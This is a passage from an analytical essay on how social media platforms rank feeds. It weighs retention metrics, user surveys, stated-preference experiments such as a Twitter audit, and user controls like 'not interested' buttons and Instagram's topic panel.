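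Meta tested the rule for 14 days:

| Measure | Change | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | ±0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169% | ±0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188% | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% | ±1.3 |

The paper describes these changes both as percentages and as percentage points, but only a relative percentage makes sense for sessions per user, which is a count. On that reading, 10,000 sessions became 10,003, and the true gain could be anywhere from less than one extra session to about six. Someone who opens the app five times a day would open it roughly one extra time every two years. That gain may be worth having for a company with billions of sessions, but we can infer very little from it about any one person's life.

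The falls in reports and "not interested" feedback are larger, and they are better evidence that users benefited. But the paper lists only statistically significant changes, and none of them is a survey result, so it's unclear whether people thought any better of what they saw. Bakhshi and colleagues write that their results "do not by themselves establish longer-run user value effects", and that a question about one video doesn't cover the rest of the session.

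### Two Meta results that seem to disagree

In the prediction test, neither "worth your time" nor "match your interests" added anything significant. Yet Meta reports that its interest survey model, trained on answers to the second question, improved a top-level retention metric everywhere the company deployed it. Meta doesn't say by how much or over what period.

The simplest explanation is that the two tests differ in sensitivity. The prediction test's accuracy had a margin of 0.3 percentage points, while a large live test can detect far smaller effects, such as a 0.03% rise in sessions. A signal can therefore look useless in a prediction test and still produce a measurable gain in a live one.

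The tests also differ in how much they change. One badly chosen video seldom decides whether somebody comes back tomorrow, so a survey answer about it should not predict much. The interest model affects the whole feed every day, including which videos the system gathers in the first place.

The gain may have come mostly from behaviour data rather than the surveys, since the interest model builds on the main model's engagement predictions. Meta reports no comparison with a similar model trained on behaviour alone.

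"Retention" may also mean different things in the two cases. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models was associated with long-term retention. Other models were not, and the results depended on the survey's wording, the time scale and whether the platform counted views or sessions. As of 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this question.

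The difference in sensitivity is enough to reconcile the two results. But if Meta chose its survey question only by how well the answers predict return, it would drop "worth your time", the question that comes closest to asking what a video was worth. The data are consistent with that question being a poor measure of worth, but also with it being a good measure and people returning for other reasons, such as habit.

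### When the first weeks mislead

Older evidence shows that even the direction of an effect can differ between a short test and a longer one. When YouTube started to demote videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the holdout group. Cunningham and colleagues take this case from John Doerr's 2018 book *Measure What Matters*. They also describe a Facebook experiment in which some users' feeds had fewer ranking penalties for low-quality posts, such as clickbait. According to a 2019 document, these users had about 0.4% more post views after one month. After two years, they were less active than everyone else.

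Facebook had a similar experience with notifications. It sent some users far fewer of them and saw usage fall, but continued the experiment for a year. According to *Analytics at Meta* (2023), usage gradually rose until these users were using Facebook more than before, and they were also more satisfied.

One explanation, from the two-selves model, is that moreish content lengthens a session immediately, but people need time to learn that the app leaves them worse off and to open it less often. A two-week test would capture the longer sessions but miss most of the learning.

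None of these three changes relied on survey answers, though, so they are better evidence for running long tests than for surveying users. Companies also like to share success stories, so the public record may include too few demotions after which watch time fell and never recovered.

At least once, Facebook weakened a survey-based ranking because it reduced visits. In 2020 it trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" and demoted them. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that objectionable posts became less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. An internal summary said the results were good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This version left more objectionable posts in the feed but did not reduce sessions, and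 Facebook launched it.

A Facebook spokesman told Roose and colleagues that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent. In this case, though, the survey answers influenced the feed only as long as they didn't reduce visits. The report doesn't give the length of the first test, so outsiders can't tell whether sessions would have recovered, as YouTube's watch time did.

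### Why satisfaction hardly moves

If retention is an unreliable guide to what people value, a platform could judge a ranking by user surveys instead, but changes to the ranking seldom move survey results by much. In 2018 Facebook rebuilt its feed around "meaningful social interactions", which gave more weight to exchanges between people. According to internal documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the share of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users who had the change and a group that had spent six months without it. When Instagram hid like counts, 2% fewer people reported comparing themselves unfavourably with others, but well-being stayed the same.

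Academic experiments have given similar results. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* describes three experiments around the 2020 US election. Altering people's feeds for three months changed what they saw and how much they engaged, but did not notably change their attitudes.

The effects are hard to detect because they are small compared with the differences between people. Researchers measure them in standard deviations, a unit for how widely people's answers vary. Cunningham and colleagues put the typical effect of a ranking change on broad outcomes such as well-being below 0.05 standard deviations. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of one point, that is as if one person in twenty had moved up by a point. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d*, a simple comparison needs about

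16 / *d*²

answers in each group. For an effect of 0.05 that is 6,400 answers, and for 0.01 it is 160,000. If 2% of people respond, the platform has to survey 320,000 people per group in the first case and eight million in the second. Return visits need no response from anyone, so a company can detect tiny changes in retention within two weeks. This gives retention an advantage in product decisions that has nothing to do with which measure is closer to what users value.

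An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. A 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them, and diet videos that most people can ignore may harm someone with an eating disorder. Most experiments change the feed only for the people in the test, so they also miss what would happen if creators began to make different videos. A null result therefore doesn't show that ranking has no effect on well-being.

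Surveying the same people repeatedly allows a study to use smaller groups, because lasting differences between people cancel out. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, repeatedly surveyed 9,386 people around the 2024 US election. For up to six months, some participants kept their normal Facebook, Reddit and X feeds, while a browser extension gave the rest one of five alternatives, which promoted constructive posts, added news or showed politicians and groups taking unexpected positions. The researchers and their software chose the posts without using what the users had said they valued.

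The alternatives slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties and had no detectable effect on well-being. Participants' reports of their experiences over the previous two weeks got worse by 0.038 standard deviations. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2, but time on X rose by 0.32. Judged only by time spent, the experiment would have looked like a success at X. The study combined the experience scores across platforms, so it doesn't show whether people liked X less while using it more.

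Stray and colleagues think they measured lasting effects, since users seem to take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. But their extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones. Changing the phone feeds too might have had larger effects on both experience and hostility.

### Predicting return without asking

A platform whose goal is retention may not need surveys. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, says that platforms rank by engagement to retain users. In the newest work, researchers try to find which of a user's current behaviours best predicts that they will return later.

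*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest looks for behaviour that precedes a lasting increase in use. Pinterest started with people who had used the app on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them went on to use it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Pinterest then used a model to search roughly a thousand candidate signals for those that distinguished this 4% from the rest.

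Clicks were a misleading sign of later activity. People were more active later after days when they clicked more than usual, but less active after days when they clicked more *per image shown*. Total clicks largely reflect how much a person scrolled. Saving images and following one image to related ones predicted more later activity, whether measured in total or per image shown. Looking briefly at many subjects predicted less later activity once the researchers adjusted for the number of images shown, while exploring several subjects in depth predicted more.

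Wang and colleagues infer from these findings that deeper actions lead to longer sessions, and longer sessions to a faster return. People whose sessions lasted more than 20 minutes came back about 2.7 hours sooner than the others. They acknowledge that the evidence is observational. Keen users save more, stay longer and return sooner, so the same pattern could appear even if saving had no effect on return.

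Pinterest therefore tested the signals in live experiments lasting three to four weeks. Ranking images partly by whether they would lead to later downloads and screenshots raised weekly active users by 0.1% and "successful sessions", those with at least one meaningful action, by 0.36%.

Pinterest penalised images that people were likely to open and leave within a second. The overall figures for the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed retention and engagement getting worse among less active users. Opening an image for just under a second evidently meant something different for them. When Pinterest lowered the threshold to half a second for this group, retention trends were positive for everyone in a month-long test, and people hid and reported fewer images. Longer measurement can therefore also reveal losses that early results miss, the reverse of what happened at YouTube.

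Pinterest's gains and Meta's 0.030% come from different apps and measure different things, so they aren't evidence that either method is better. But they weaken the business case for surveys, because a platform that wants only return visits can get them by studying behaviour more carefully, without interrupting anyone. The argument for surveys then depends on the cases in which people come back to something they don't value.

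Pinterest's method is poorly suited to detecting those cases. Wang and colleagues say their goal is "long-term user value", but they measure it by sessions, time spent and active users. A 20-minute session followed by a quick return could mean that someone has found ideas for a new kitchen, or that they can't leave the app alone. Saves and downloads make the first more likely, since people seldom keep images out of compulsion. Asking some of these users whether the time was well spent would be a more direct test.

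### Year-long holdouts, in public

Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, a report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, propose that platforms be required to measure long-term results and publish them. Each year a platform would freeze its current design for a new holdout group and keep it frozen for at least 12 months. The only exceptions would be changes meant to prevent direct and immediate harm, such as suicidal thoughts. The platform would compare this group with everyone else on three kinds of measure:

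- Retention, such as the share of people who are still daily users after one, six and 12 months.
- Surveys or interviews about people's experiences.
- Broader benefits and harms, such as well-being or conflict.

The experiment's groups would have to be large enough to detect a difference of about one percentage point, with extra participants from populations at greater risk, such as minors and the heaviest 1% of users. An independent auditor would check the experiment every year. Platforms would also disclose how they measure long-term value and which metrics they use to judge product teams. The second disclosure may matter more, because a company can survey users about their satisfaction and still reward its engineers for increasing the number of user sessions.

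A holdout of this kind would detect the combined effect of changes that are each too small to show up in a single experiment's user survey. A platform may make dozens of such changes in a year. If twenty of them each lowered satisfaction by 0.01 standard deviations and the effects added up, the total drop would be 0.2 standard deviations, which a comparison with the frozen group could easily detect.

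Moehring and colleagues acknowledge that long experiments are expensive and that sticking with a change that looks bad at first is risky. They also warn that a company might neglect the frozen version, for instance by failing to retrain its models, which would make the new version look better than it is. A company could also do this on purpose, which is the reason for the auditor. United States courts might find that such rules violate companies' right to free speech, and Moehring and colleagues do not guarantee that the rules would survive a challenge.

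Others doubt that companies need the push. Practitioners with long experience at large platforms argue in Lawfare that any company that wants its platform to last already has to look beyond engagement. YouTube supports their view, since it stuck with its demotion of tabloid content. But Facebook scaled back its demotion of "bad for the world" posts, which suggests that companies can still back down when visits fall in the short term.

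A platform would also learn little about the effect of surveys from a yearly holdout, because the holdout compares a whole year of changes with none. If the platform added survey answers to its ranking and redesigned its video player in the same year, it could not tell which change had helped. To find out, it would need a separate group of users who get every change except the survey-based one.

The proposal by Moehring and colleagues could also still lead platforms to confuse engagement with long-term value. They insist that engagement alone doesn't prove such value, yet they list daily active use among the ways a platform might measure it. Their holdouts do require surveys as well as retention figures, and each would be misleading without the other. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users are satisfied at the start of the year, 400 are not, and nobody changes their mind. If 200 of the dissatisfied users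 quit, an in-app survey at the end of the year will find 600 satisfied users out of 800. Satisfaction will appear to have risen from 60% to 75%, although no more users are satisfied than before. To avoid this, the platform would have to survey everyone originally assigned to each group, including the people who have left.

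## Feeds ranked by what people say they want

Outside researchers can't change a platform's ranking, but they can copy the posts in someone's feed, ask that person about each one, and work out what a feed ordered by the answers would have contained. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*, did this with Twitter before it became X. (This is the same Milli who used the "See less often" button as an anchor.)

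### The Twitter audit

In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 people in the United States through a crowd-working site. All of them used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension covered the page while it copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then judged the tweets from both lists, mixed together in random order. Some took part more than once, which gave 1,730 sets of answers.

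For each tweet, participants rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. If they considered it political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and how it changed their feelings about the left and the right. Finally, they said whether they wanted to "be shown tweets like" this one when they used Twitter. A yes counted as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and a no as −1.

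The newest-first list shows what people see because of the accounts they chose to follow. Someone who follows angry commentators will see anger in any feed, so comparing a ranked feed with this list isolates what the algorithm adds.

The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger, averaging 0.55 on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"), compared with 0.35 in the newest-first list. They were also more partisan and more hostile, and they left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Milli and colleagues had predicted that the algorithm's tweets would make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankings keep users coming back, and pleasant feelings should do that. Readers did feel slightly happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

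Users' stated preference averaged 0.53 for the algorithm's tweets and 0.51 for the newest ones, so they barely preferred the algorithm's selection. For political tweets, their stated preference was 0.18 standard deviations lower for the algorithm's selection than for the newest-first one. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm makes people spend more time on the platform. Few public studies show so directly that the feed people spend more time on can differ from the one they say they prefer.

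### The same tweets in a different order

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the roughly twenty tweets each user had judged. They picked the ten the user said they most wanted and broke ties at random. They also tried a variant that took half a point off any tweet hostile to the opposing political side. Half a point is too little to push a tweet the user wanted below one the user felt indifferent about, so the rule only broke ties.

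The study's 2023 preprint gives the results for all three feeds. The figures are differences from the newest-first list, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Twitter's algorithm | Stated preference | Stated preference with tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
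| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility to the opposing side | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 | +1.11 | +1.12 |

The large gain in the last row follows from the study's design, which used the same answers to rank the feed and to score it. The rows on emotion are more informative. The feed wasn't ranked by happiness, but the tweets people said they wanted made them happier than the ones Twitter's algorithm picked. The stated-preference feed was still slightly angrier than the newest-first list, so these users seem to have wanted some anger, though much less than Twitter's algorithm showed them.

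### Less from the other side

The stated-preference feed was less hostile than Twitter's algorithmic feed mainly because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common in both, at 33% of political tweets in the stated-preference feed and 34% in the algorithmic one. The stated-preference feed was also less partisan, mainly because it left out tweets from the other side. It had a larger share of political tweets from the reader's own side, and a smaller share from the other, than either the algorithmic feed or the newest-first feed.

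Showing fewer tweets from political opponents to readers who want fewer is not a fault if the ranking is meant only to give people what they ask for. It may be one if the ranking is also meant to serve democracy, which may require people to hear their opponents. The study found no significant difference between the feed ranked by stated preferences and Twitter's own feed in how readers felt about either side, but it measured those feelings only right after each tweet.

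The tie-break cut attacks on the reader's opponents considerably, to 17% of political tweets, and users wanted the resulting feed just as much. This was possible because people had said yes to so many tweets. The average answer in the stated-preference feed was 0.89, close to the maximum of 1, and when someone wants more than ten tweets, something other than their answers has to decide which ten they see. A designer can break the tie in a way that reduces hostility without overruling anyone, although the designer is then the one deciding how to break it.

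Users may also have rejected the other side's tweets because the available ones were unpleasant. The algorithm had picked about half of the pool for engagement, so civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce.

On Facebook, ranking by stated preferences appears likely to increase racial diversity instead. Agan, Davenport and colleagues, in *Automating Automaticity*, found that the News Feed was less likely to show white users their Black friends' posts, and less likely to show Muslim users their Hindu friends' posts. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, the difference by race remained after the researchers accounted for how much users said they wanted to see each post. The researchers found no such bias in Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more deliberately.

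Ranking by answers might therefore show people more from other races and religions but less from the other party. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own race is partly an automatic habit, which shows up in clicks, while favouring one's own party is also a considered preference. Alternatively, people may find it easier to tell a researcher that they don't want to hear from the other party than that they don't want to hear from another race.

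### Recommending what people would ideally read

Unlike the Twitter audit, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, used people's stated preferences to change what they saw, though they recommended a single article instead of a feed. They first asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read each of 52 news articles, and trained models to predict both answers. New participants then reacted to 42 of the articles, and the models used these reactions to recommend one of the remaining ten. One group got the article they were predicted to most "actually" want to read, another got the one they were predicted to most "ideally" want to read, and a third got one at random.

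The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models disagreed. Everyone read the recommended article in the end, whether or not they had chosen it, and rated it on seven-point scales:

| Outcome | "Actual" preference | "Ideal" preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyment | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Time well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Feeling better off | 3.20 | 3.91 |
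| Likely to use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People were more satisfied in the moment with the "actual" recommendations, but they rated the "ideal" ones higher when they judged what the reading had done for them. A platform that counted clicks would have picked the "actual" model. However, that model was also trained on stated answers, so the experiment compares answers to two questions rather than answers with behaviour. Saying you would use a service again also takes much less effort than going back to it.

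The "ideal" model more often recommended personal finance tips, while the "actual" model more often recommended a celebrity-style paternity scandal. People know which is supposed to leave them better off, so some may have answered accordingly without ever changing how they handle money.

### Twenty young adults and an imagined reader

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* examines the same conflict in 20 Americans aged 18 to 24. In a survey, they had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. Half the posts came from better sources, such as established news outlets and fact-checkers, and half from unreliable, conspiratorial or highly partisan ones. Participants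 gave significantly more coins to the better sources but didn't engage with them more.

The study can't show how common this gap is, because the researchers excluded the four people who didn't have one. Their criterion for a gap was also easy to meet. People counted as having one if they engaged with a low-quality post and gave that kind of post at most one coin, but even an equal split of ten coins among eight posts would give each only 1.25.

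In a video interview, each participant then built a feed for an imagined 24-year-old liberal activist, 18-year-old undecided voter or 21-year-old conservative. Participants named the values the feed should follow, then ranked or removed each of 15 posts. Afterwards they saw the same posts ranked by the engagement each had originally received. The participants' feeds resembled this ranking less than random shuffles did, and had more trustworthy sources at the top.

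Participants blamed the gap mostly on the platforms. They said that controversy attracts reactions, that platforms make money from it, and that the most opinionated people react most and so have too much influence. One participant had liked a single conspiracy post and then saw many more. Nobody tested these explanations, but the one about opinionated people is a reason to survey users at random.

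Four of the 20 participants built feeds much like the engagement-based one. Two did so on purpose, and one of them reasoned that a company wants people to stay on its site. The other two wanted a trustworthy, educational feed but couldn't tell which sources were reliable. Ranking by stated preference has the same weakness, since someone who wants accurate news may still say yes to a false story that looks accurate.

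The participants' feeds mixed left and right about as much as the engagement-based feed did. The researchers take this as a sign that ranking by stated preference need not create echo chambers. The Twitter audit is better evidence on this point because its participants judged tweets for their own feeds, from accounts they followed or that Twitter had picked for them. In the interviews, people chose for somebody else from a set of posts that the researchers had balanced in advance. A person can easily believe that an undecided 18-year-old should hear both sides and still skip posts from one side in their own feed.

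### Answers that make a good impression

The researchers used imagined people to reduce social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Participants had less reason to defend their own habits when arranging someone else's feed. But this also changed the question from what they wanted to what the imagined person ought to see, and they still had to explain every choice to an interviewer. The way they divided their coins in the survey matched the feeds they later built better than it matched the engagement-based feed. This shows that their answers were consistent, but people trying to make a good impression can also answer consistently.

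The Twitter audit has a similar problem. Participants said whether they wanted to see more tweets like a given one only after they had judged how angry it was and, if it was political, whether it was hostile. Someone who has just labelled a tweet hostile may hesitate to ask for more like it. If so, the audit overstates how much ranking by preference would reduce anger on a platform that asked users only whether they wanted more tweets like it.

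Attacks on people's opponents were as common in the stated-preference feed as in Twitter's, which suggests that people were not answering mainly to look good. If they had been, they would presumably have turned down these attacks, unless they thought such attacks were respectable.

### Living with the new feed

Several recent field experiments have changed live feeds using criteria the researchers chose rather than users' survey answers. Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation* describes one by Piccardi and colleagues, in which an extension moved posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. Stray and colleagues, who ran the six-month experiment on three platforms, put the effect on people's feelings about the two parties at 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Showing people fewer of these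 posts did not reduce how much they liked and shared, as Milli and colleagues point out, so a calmer feed does not necessarily reduce engagement.

Bluesky is a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. Researchers assigned 2,000 Republicans and Democrats to one of three ranking algorithms on Bluesky for two months around the 2024 election, according to Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research. The engagement-based feed amplified outrage and toxic political posts. Northwestern University (2026) reports that a fairly simple redesign that made the feed more diverse reduced this amplification without worsening people's overall experience. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and Widmer (2026) switched X users between the chronological and algorithmic feeds for seven weeks and found that moving to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and shifted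 political opinions.

These experiments make it more plausible that the differences in the Twitter audit would matter to people who used such feeds over time. Other studies come closer to ranking by what people say they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred feeds built from interviews with them 48% of the time and a baseline feed 29% of the time. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* reordered X feeds by values that users had chosen.

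A platform could not reproduce the audit's feed exactly, because Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by each user's real answers and a platform has to predict them. Its predictions may be as weak as the 0.2 correlation that one company reported to Cunningham and colleagues. But a platform can choose from a thousand posts instead of twenty. If answers follow a bell curve, picking the best ten of twenty with perfect knowledge raises the average answer by about 0.8 standard deviations. Picking ten of a thousand using predictions with a correlation of 0.2 raises it by about 0.5. Weak predictions could therefore deliver much of the gain in satisfaction, if the thousand posts are as good on average as the twenty tweets were.

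The effects on anger and political diversity are harder to predict for the larger pool, which might contain many civil posts from the other side or many more attacks on that side. The audit's participants were also younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats (56% compared with 43%).

The audit also gave the people who write tweets no time to respond. They had been writing for a feed that rewards engagement, and users had partly chosen whom to follow from what the algorithm showed them. The algorithm had therefore already shaped the newest-first list, and the comparison may understate the algorithm's influence. Stray and colleagues expect that their own feeds would reduce polarisation more if a whole platform adopted them, partly because creators would adapt. Under stated-preference ranking, creators might adapt for the worse. Readers in the audit were happy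 to keep seeing attacks on their opponents, so creators who wanted an audience would have good reason to write more of them.

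## Buttons, settings and plain-language instructions

Users can also tell a platform what they want without waiting for a survey. Most feeds have a "not interested" button, many have settings for topics or sensitive content, and several platforms now let people type a request in ordinary language. Most people never use these controls, and those who do often can't tell whether anything has changed.

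### What a "not interested" click does

On Facebook, tapping the X in the corner of a post hides it and, according to Meta's *User Control*, trains the system to deliver fewer posts like it. Identifying similar posts is harder than hiding one, because the tap doesn't show why the user rejected it. Someone who hides a make-up tutorial may dislike make-up, the presenter or the music, or may have already seen five tutorials that day. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* says only that the system "will attempt" to filter out similar content.

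Other settings work as fixed rules. A vegetarian can add "steak" to a list of hidden words, and Meta will hide suggested posts with that word in the caption or hashtags. Users can also switch off suggested posts for 30 days. These rules are predictable but crude, since an uncaptioned photo of a steak gets past the word filter.

A click can also change what other people see. In 2022 Facebook used light negative feedback, such as taps on the X, to train a model that predicts whether a user will dislike a post, and added the prediction to its ranking. According to internal documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite, more people then called posts "worth your time" (+3.3%) and said that posts led to useful political discussions (+4.3%). Viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%. Negative reactions were about 0.5% as common as positive ones, so the feed improved for many people who had never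 given one. The survey answers are good evidence of the improvement because Facebook had not trained the model on them.

A user who clicks "not interested" may still notice no change in their feed. In X's published formula, the December weights were 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested". Suppose the model estimates a 30% chance that a user will like a cookery post and a 0.1% chance that they will mark it "not interested". On those two terms alone, the post scores 0.212 − 0.056, or about 0.157. The user then rejects a similar post, and the model raises its "not interested" estimate to 0.15%. The next cookery post scores about 0.129. If the best alternative scores 0.12, the user still gets another cookery post, even though the system has counted the click.

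### Testing YouTube's buttons

The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, ran the best-known test of such buttons. *Does This Button Work?* (2022) analysed data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension that added a "stop recommending" button to YouTube videos. Mozilla randomly assigned each volunteer to a group, which determined whether pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or none. The researchers then measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected one.

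Compared with sending no feedback, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, and removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%. "Dislike" prevented 12%, and "Not interested", the button that seems made for this purpose, prevented only 11%.

A later audit, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024), found almost the opposite using automated accounts instead of volunteers. Each account watched many videos on one topic, then repeatedly used a single method to try to remove that topic from its recommendations. Clicking "Not interested" on the homepage worked best, removing 88% of the topic's recommendations on average. Neither the watching nor the clicking had much effect on the recommendations beside a video.

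The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies tested the button under different conditions. The automated accounts had short histories built around a single topic and clicked the button repeatedly. Mozilla's volunteers had real histories, some going back years, and used the button when they chose to. YouTube may also have changed between the studies. Most likely, the button works for people who keep clicking it, but few people do so if they see no result from the first few clicks.

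For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 people who used Chinese apps such as Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and Xiaohongshu, which mixes posts and short videos. One interviewee said that after she clicked "Not interested", the app stopped recommending closely related posts but kept suggesting "somewhat related items". She concluded that changing the recommendations took repeated feedback, so she used the button less.

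### Effort, defaults and trust

Most platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues held said that at most a few percent of their users actively used ranking controls other than following accounts. On Twitter in 2022, between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of the algorithmic feed.

People who don't use a control may still be dissatisfied with what they see. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, which became public through a lawsuit by Massachusetts, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden.

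If the people in the two conditions were similar, the default alone determined the setting for about a third of them (35% minus 0.72%). For these users, an untouched setting tells the platform very little about what they want. But about 65% of people turned the counts back on, so people will change a setting when the default bothers them enough and they can find the switch. We can't tell from these figures whether the third who accepted either default had no preference or had a mild one that wasn't worth the trouble.

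Effort and awareness affect how many people use controls. Other Meta documents from 2022 found that young users rarely changed their settings, and some said in surveys that trying to change their notifications was "overwhelming". In a survey of 300 American adults that Liu, Wu and Resnick ran alongside their audit, 44% didn't know that YouTube's "Not interested" button existed. Platforms have raised usage by introducing controls when people sign up, prompting them during a session, and putting the control on every item. One platform raised it as much as tenfold. An increase of that size could take usage from 1% of users to 10%, but the great majority would still give no feedback.

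Trust probably matters too, though the evidence is thinner. A person who clicks and sees no change can reasonably give up, even if the click had an effect. Platforms could make the effect visible, for example by showing which topic a click has lowered and by how much. The workshop found no strong evidence that explaining recommendations affects retention, but telling people whether a button works is worthwhile even if it doesn't.

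### Teaching the algorithm by skipping

Many users steer their feeds without using a control. The 34 people Li and colleagues interviewed between December 2022 and April 2023 described taking ordinary actions so that the platform would draw a conclusion from them. The researchers call this "intentional implicit feedback".

| What people did to shape their feed | Interviewees (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Marked a post "Not interested" | 21 |
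| Deliberately ignored a post or swiped past it | 20 |
| Searched for something in order to change the feed | 19 |
| Clicked on posts to get more like them | 14 |
| Stopped using the app for a while, or switched to another | 12 |
| Lingered on a post | 4 |
| Liked a post for the algorithm's benefit | 2 |
| Spoke aloud, believing that the app was listening | 1 |

These numbers are consistent with the low uptake that platforms report, because the study recruited active users, most of them aged 18 to 25, and counted anyone who mentioned an action even once. It shows that some users deliberately teach the recommender, and why, but not how common this is.

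People often preferred skipping because it was quicker and milder. One interviewee wouldn't mark posts "Not interested" because she thought the posts might not reach those who needed them if many people did so. Another felt that even dull posts showed parts of the real world and didn't deserve the label. Both wanted to see fewer posts of a certain kind without condemning them, but their apps had no button for doing so.

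Searching is a stronger way to influence recommendations, but it can have unwanted effects. One interviewee who looked up exam centres got posts about good-luck rituals, which made her anxious. Another had searched so often for one anime series that the app kept recommending its merchandise after she had moved on to another series, and searching for the new series didn't help.

In Shirali's model, a music listener has to turn down songs they enjoy to change what the algorithm offers. The interviews suggest that some people make a similar sacrifice, such as giving up an app for days to let the recommendations "cool down". Their strategies also make behaviour harder for a platform to interpret. If someone who likes cat videos swipes past them to get more variety, a satisfaction model will wrongly infer that the person has lost interest in them. A button for "I like this, but show me something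 else for now" would convey the same wish without the false signal.

### Lists of topics

Until recently, a platform could not easily show people what it had inferred about their interests. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* reproduces a June 2026 essay in which Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, explains why. Ranking systems represent each post as an embedding, a list of numbers that acts like coordinates on a map. A photo of an actor's outfit lies close to a video by the actor's stylist, and both lie close to "men's fashion". But the system had only the coordinates, which people can't interpret. Language models can now name a cluster of nearby posts.

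Instagram uses such names in a panel called "Your Algorithm". It lists the topics the system has inferred from a person's activity and lets the person remove some and add others. Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* (2026) dates the first test, on short videos (Reels), to October 2025. Instagram added the panel to its Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June. TikTok has a similar tool, but its users choose from generic categories such as travel or current affairs, according to Search Engine Land.

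Mosseri's essay doesn't explain how much a chosen topic counts. A simple method would be to measure how close each post lies to the topic on the map, from 0 to 1, and add a bonus:

score = predicted engagement + *b* × closeness to the topic

Suppose a user adds "snowboarding". A comedy clip has a predicted engagement of 0.8 and a closeness of 0.1, while a snowboarding clip has 0.6 and 0.9. The snowboarding clip ranks first only if *b* is greater than 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. The company sets *b*, as it does the weight *w* in the example of the two clips, so it controls whether the user's choice of topic changes which clip ranks first.

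A reporter's trial in Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* suggests that the number isn't trivial. The reporter added "snowboarding" and later opened Reels to find a clip with that label at the top. The feature had worked, although the clip was mislabelled and showed freestyle skiing. One person's experience with one topic is weak evidence, and an independent audit of the panel would be much stronger.

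The company also decides which requests are possible. The reporter tried to ask for fewer "ads" and got an error message. Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, pointed out that people could not use the panel to ask for more posts from accounts they follow. They can switch to a separate feed of those accounts' posts, newest first, but that replaces the recommendations instead of adjusting them. Mosseri writes that Instagram is working on requests for people, moods and types of content.

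Social Media Today expects that people "won't use" the panel, and suspects that Meta is counting on that, since recommendations based on behaviour drive its growth in engagement. Mosseri argues that giving people more influence is in the company's interest. The uptake figures support Social Media Today's prediction, at least while the panel stays in a menu. In June, The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026) reported that Mosseri had shown prototypes that would open the panel with a gesture in the feed or a button on each Reel. Similar changes raised usage elsewhere.

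### Typing a request

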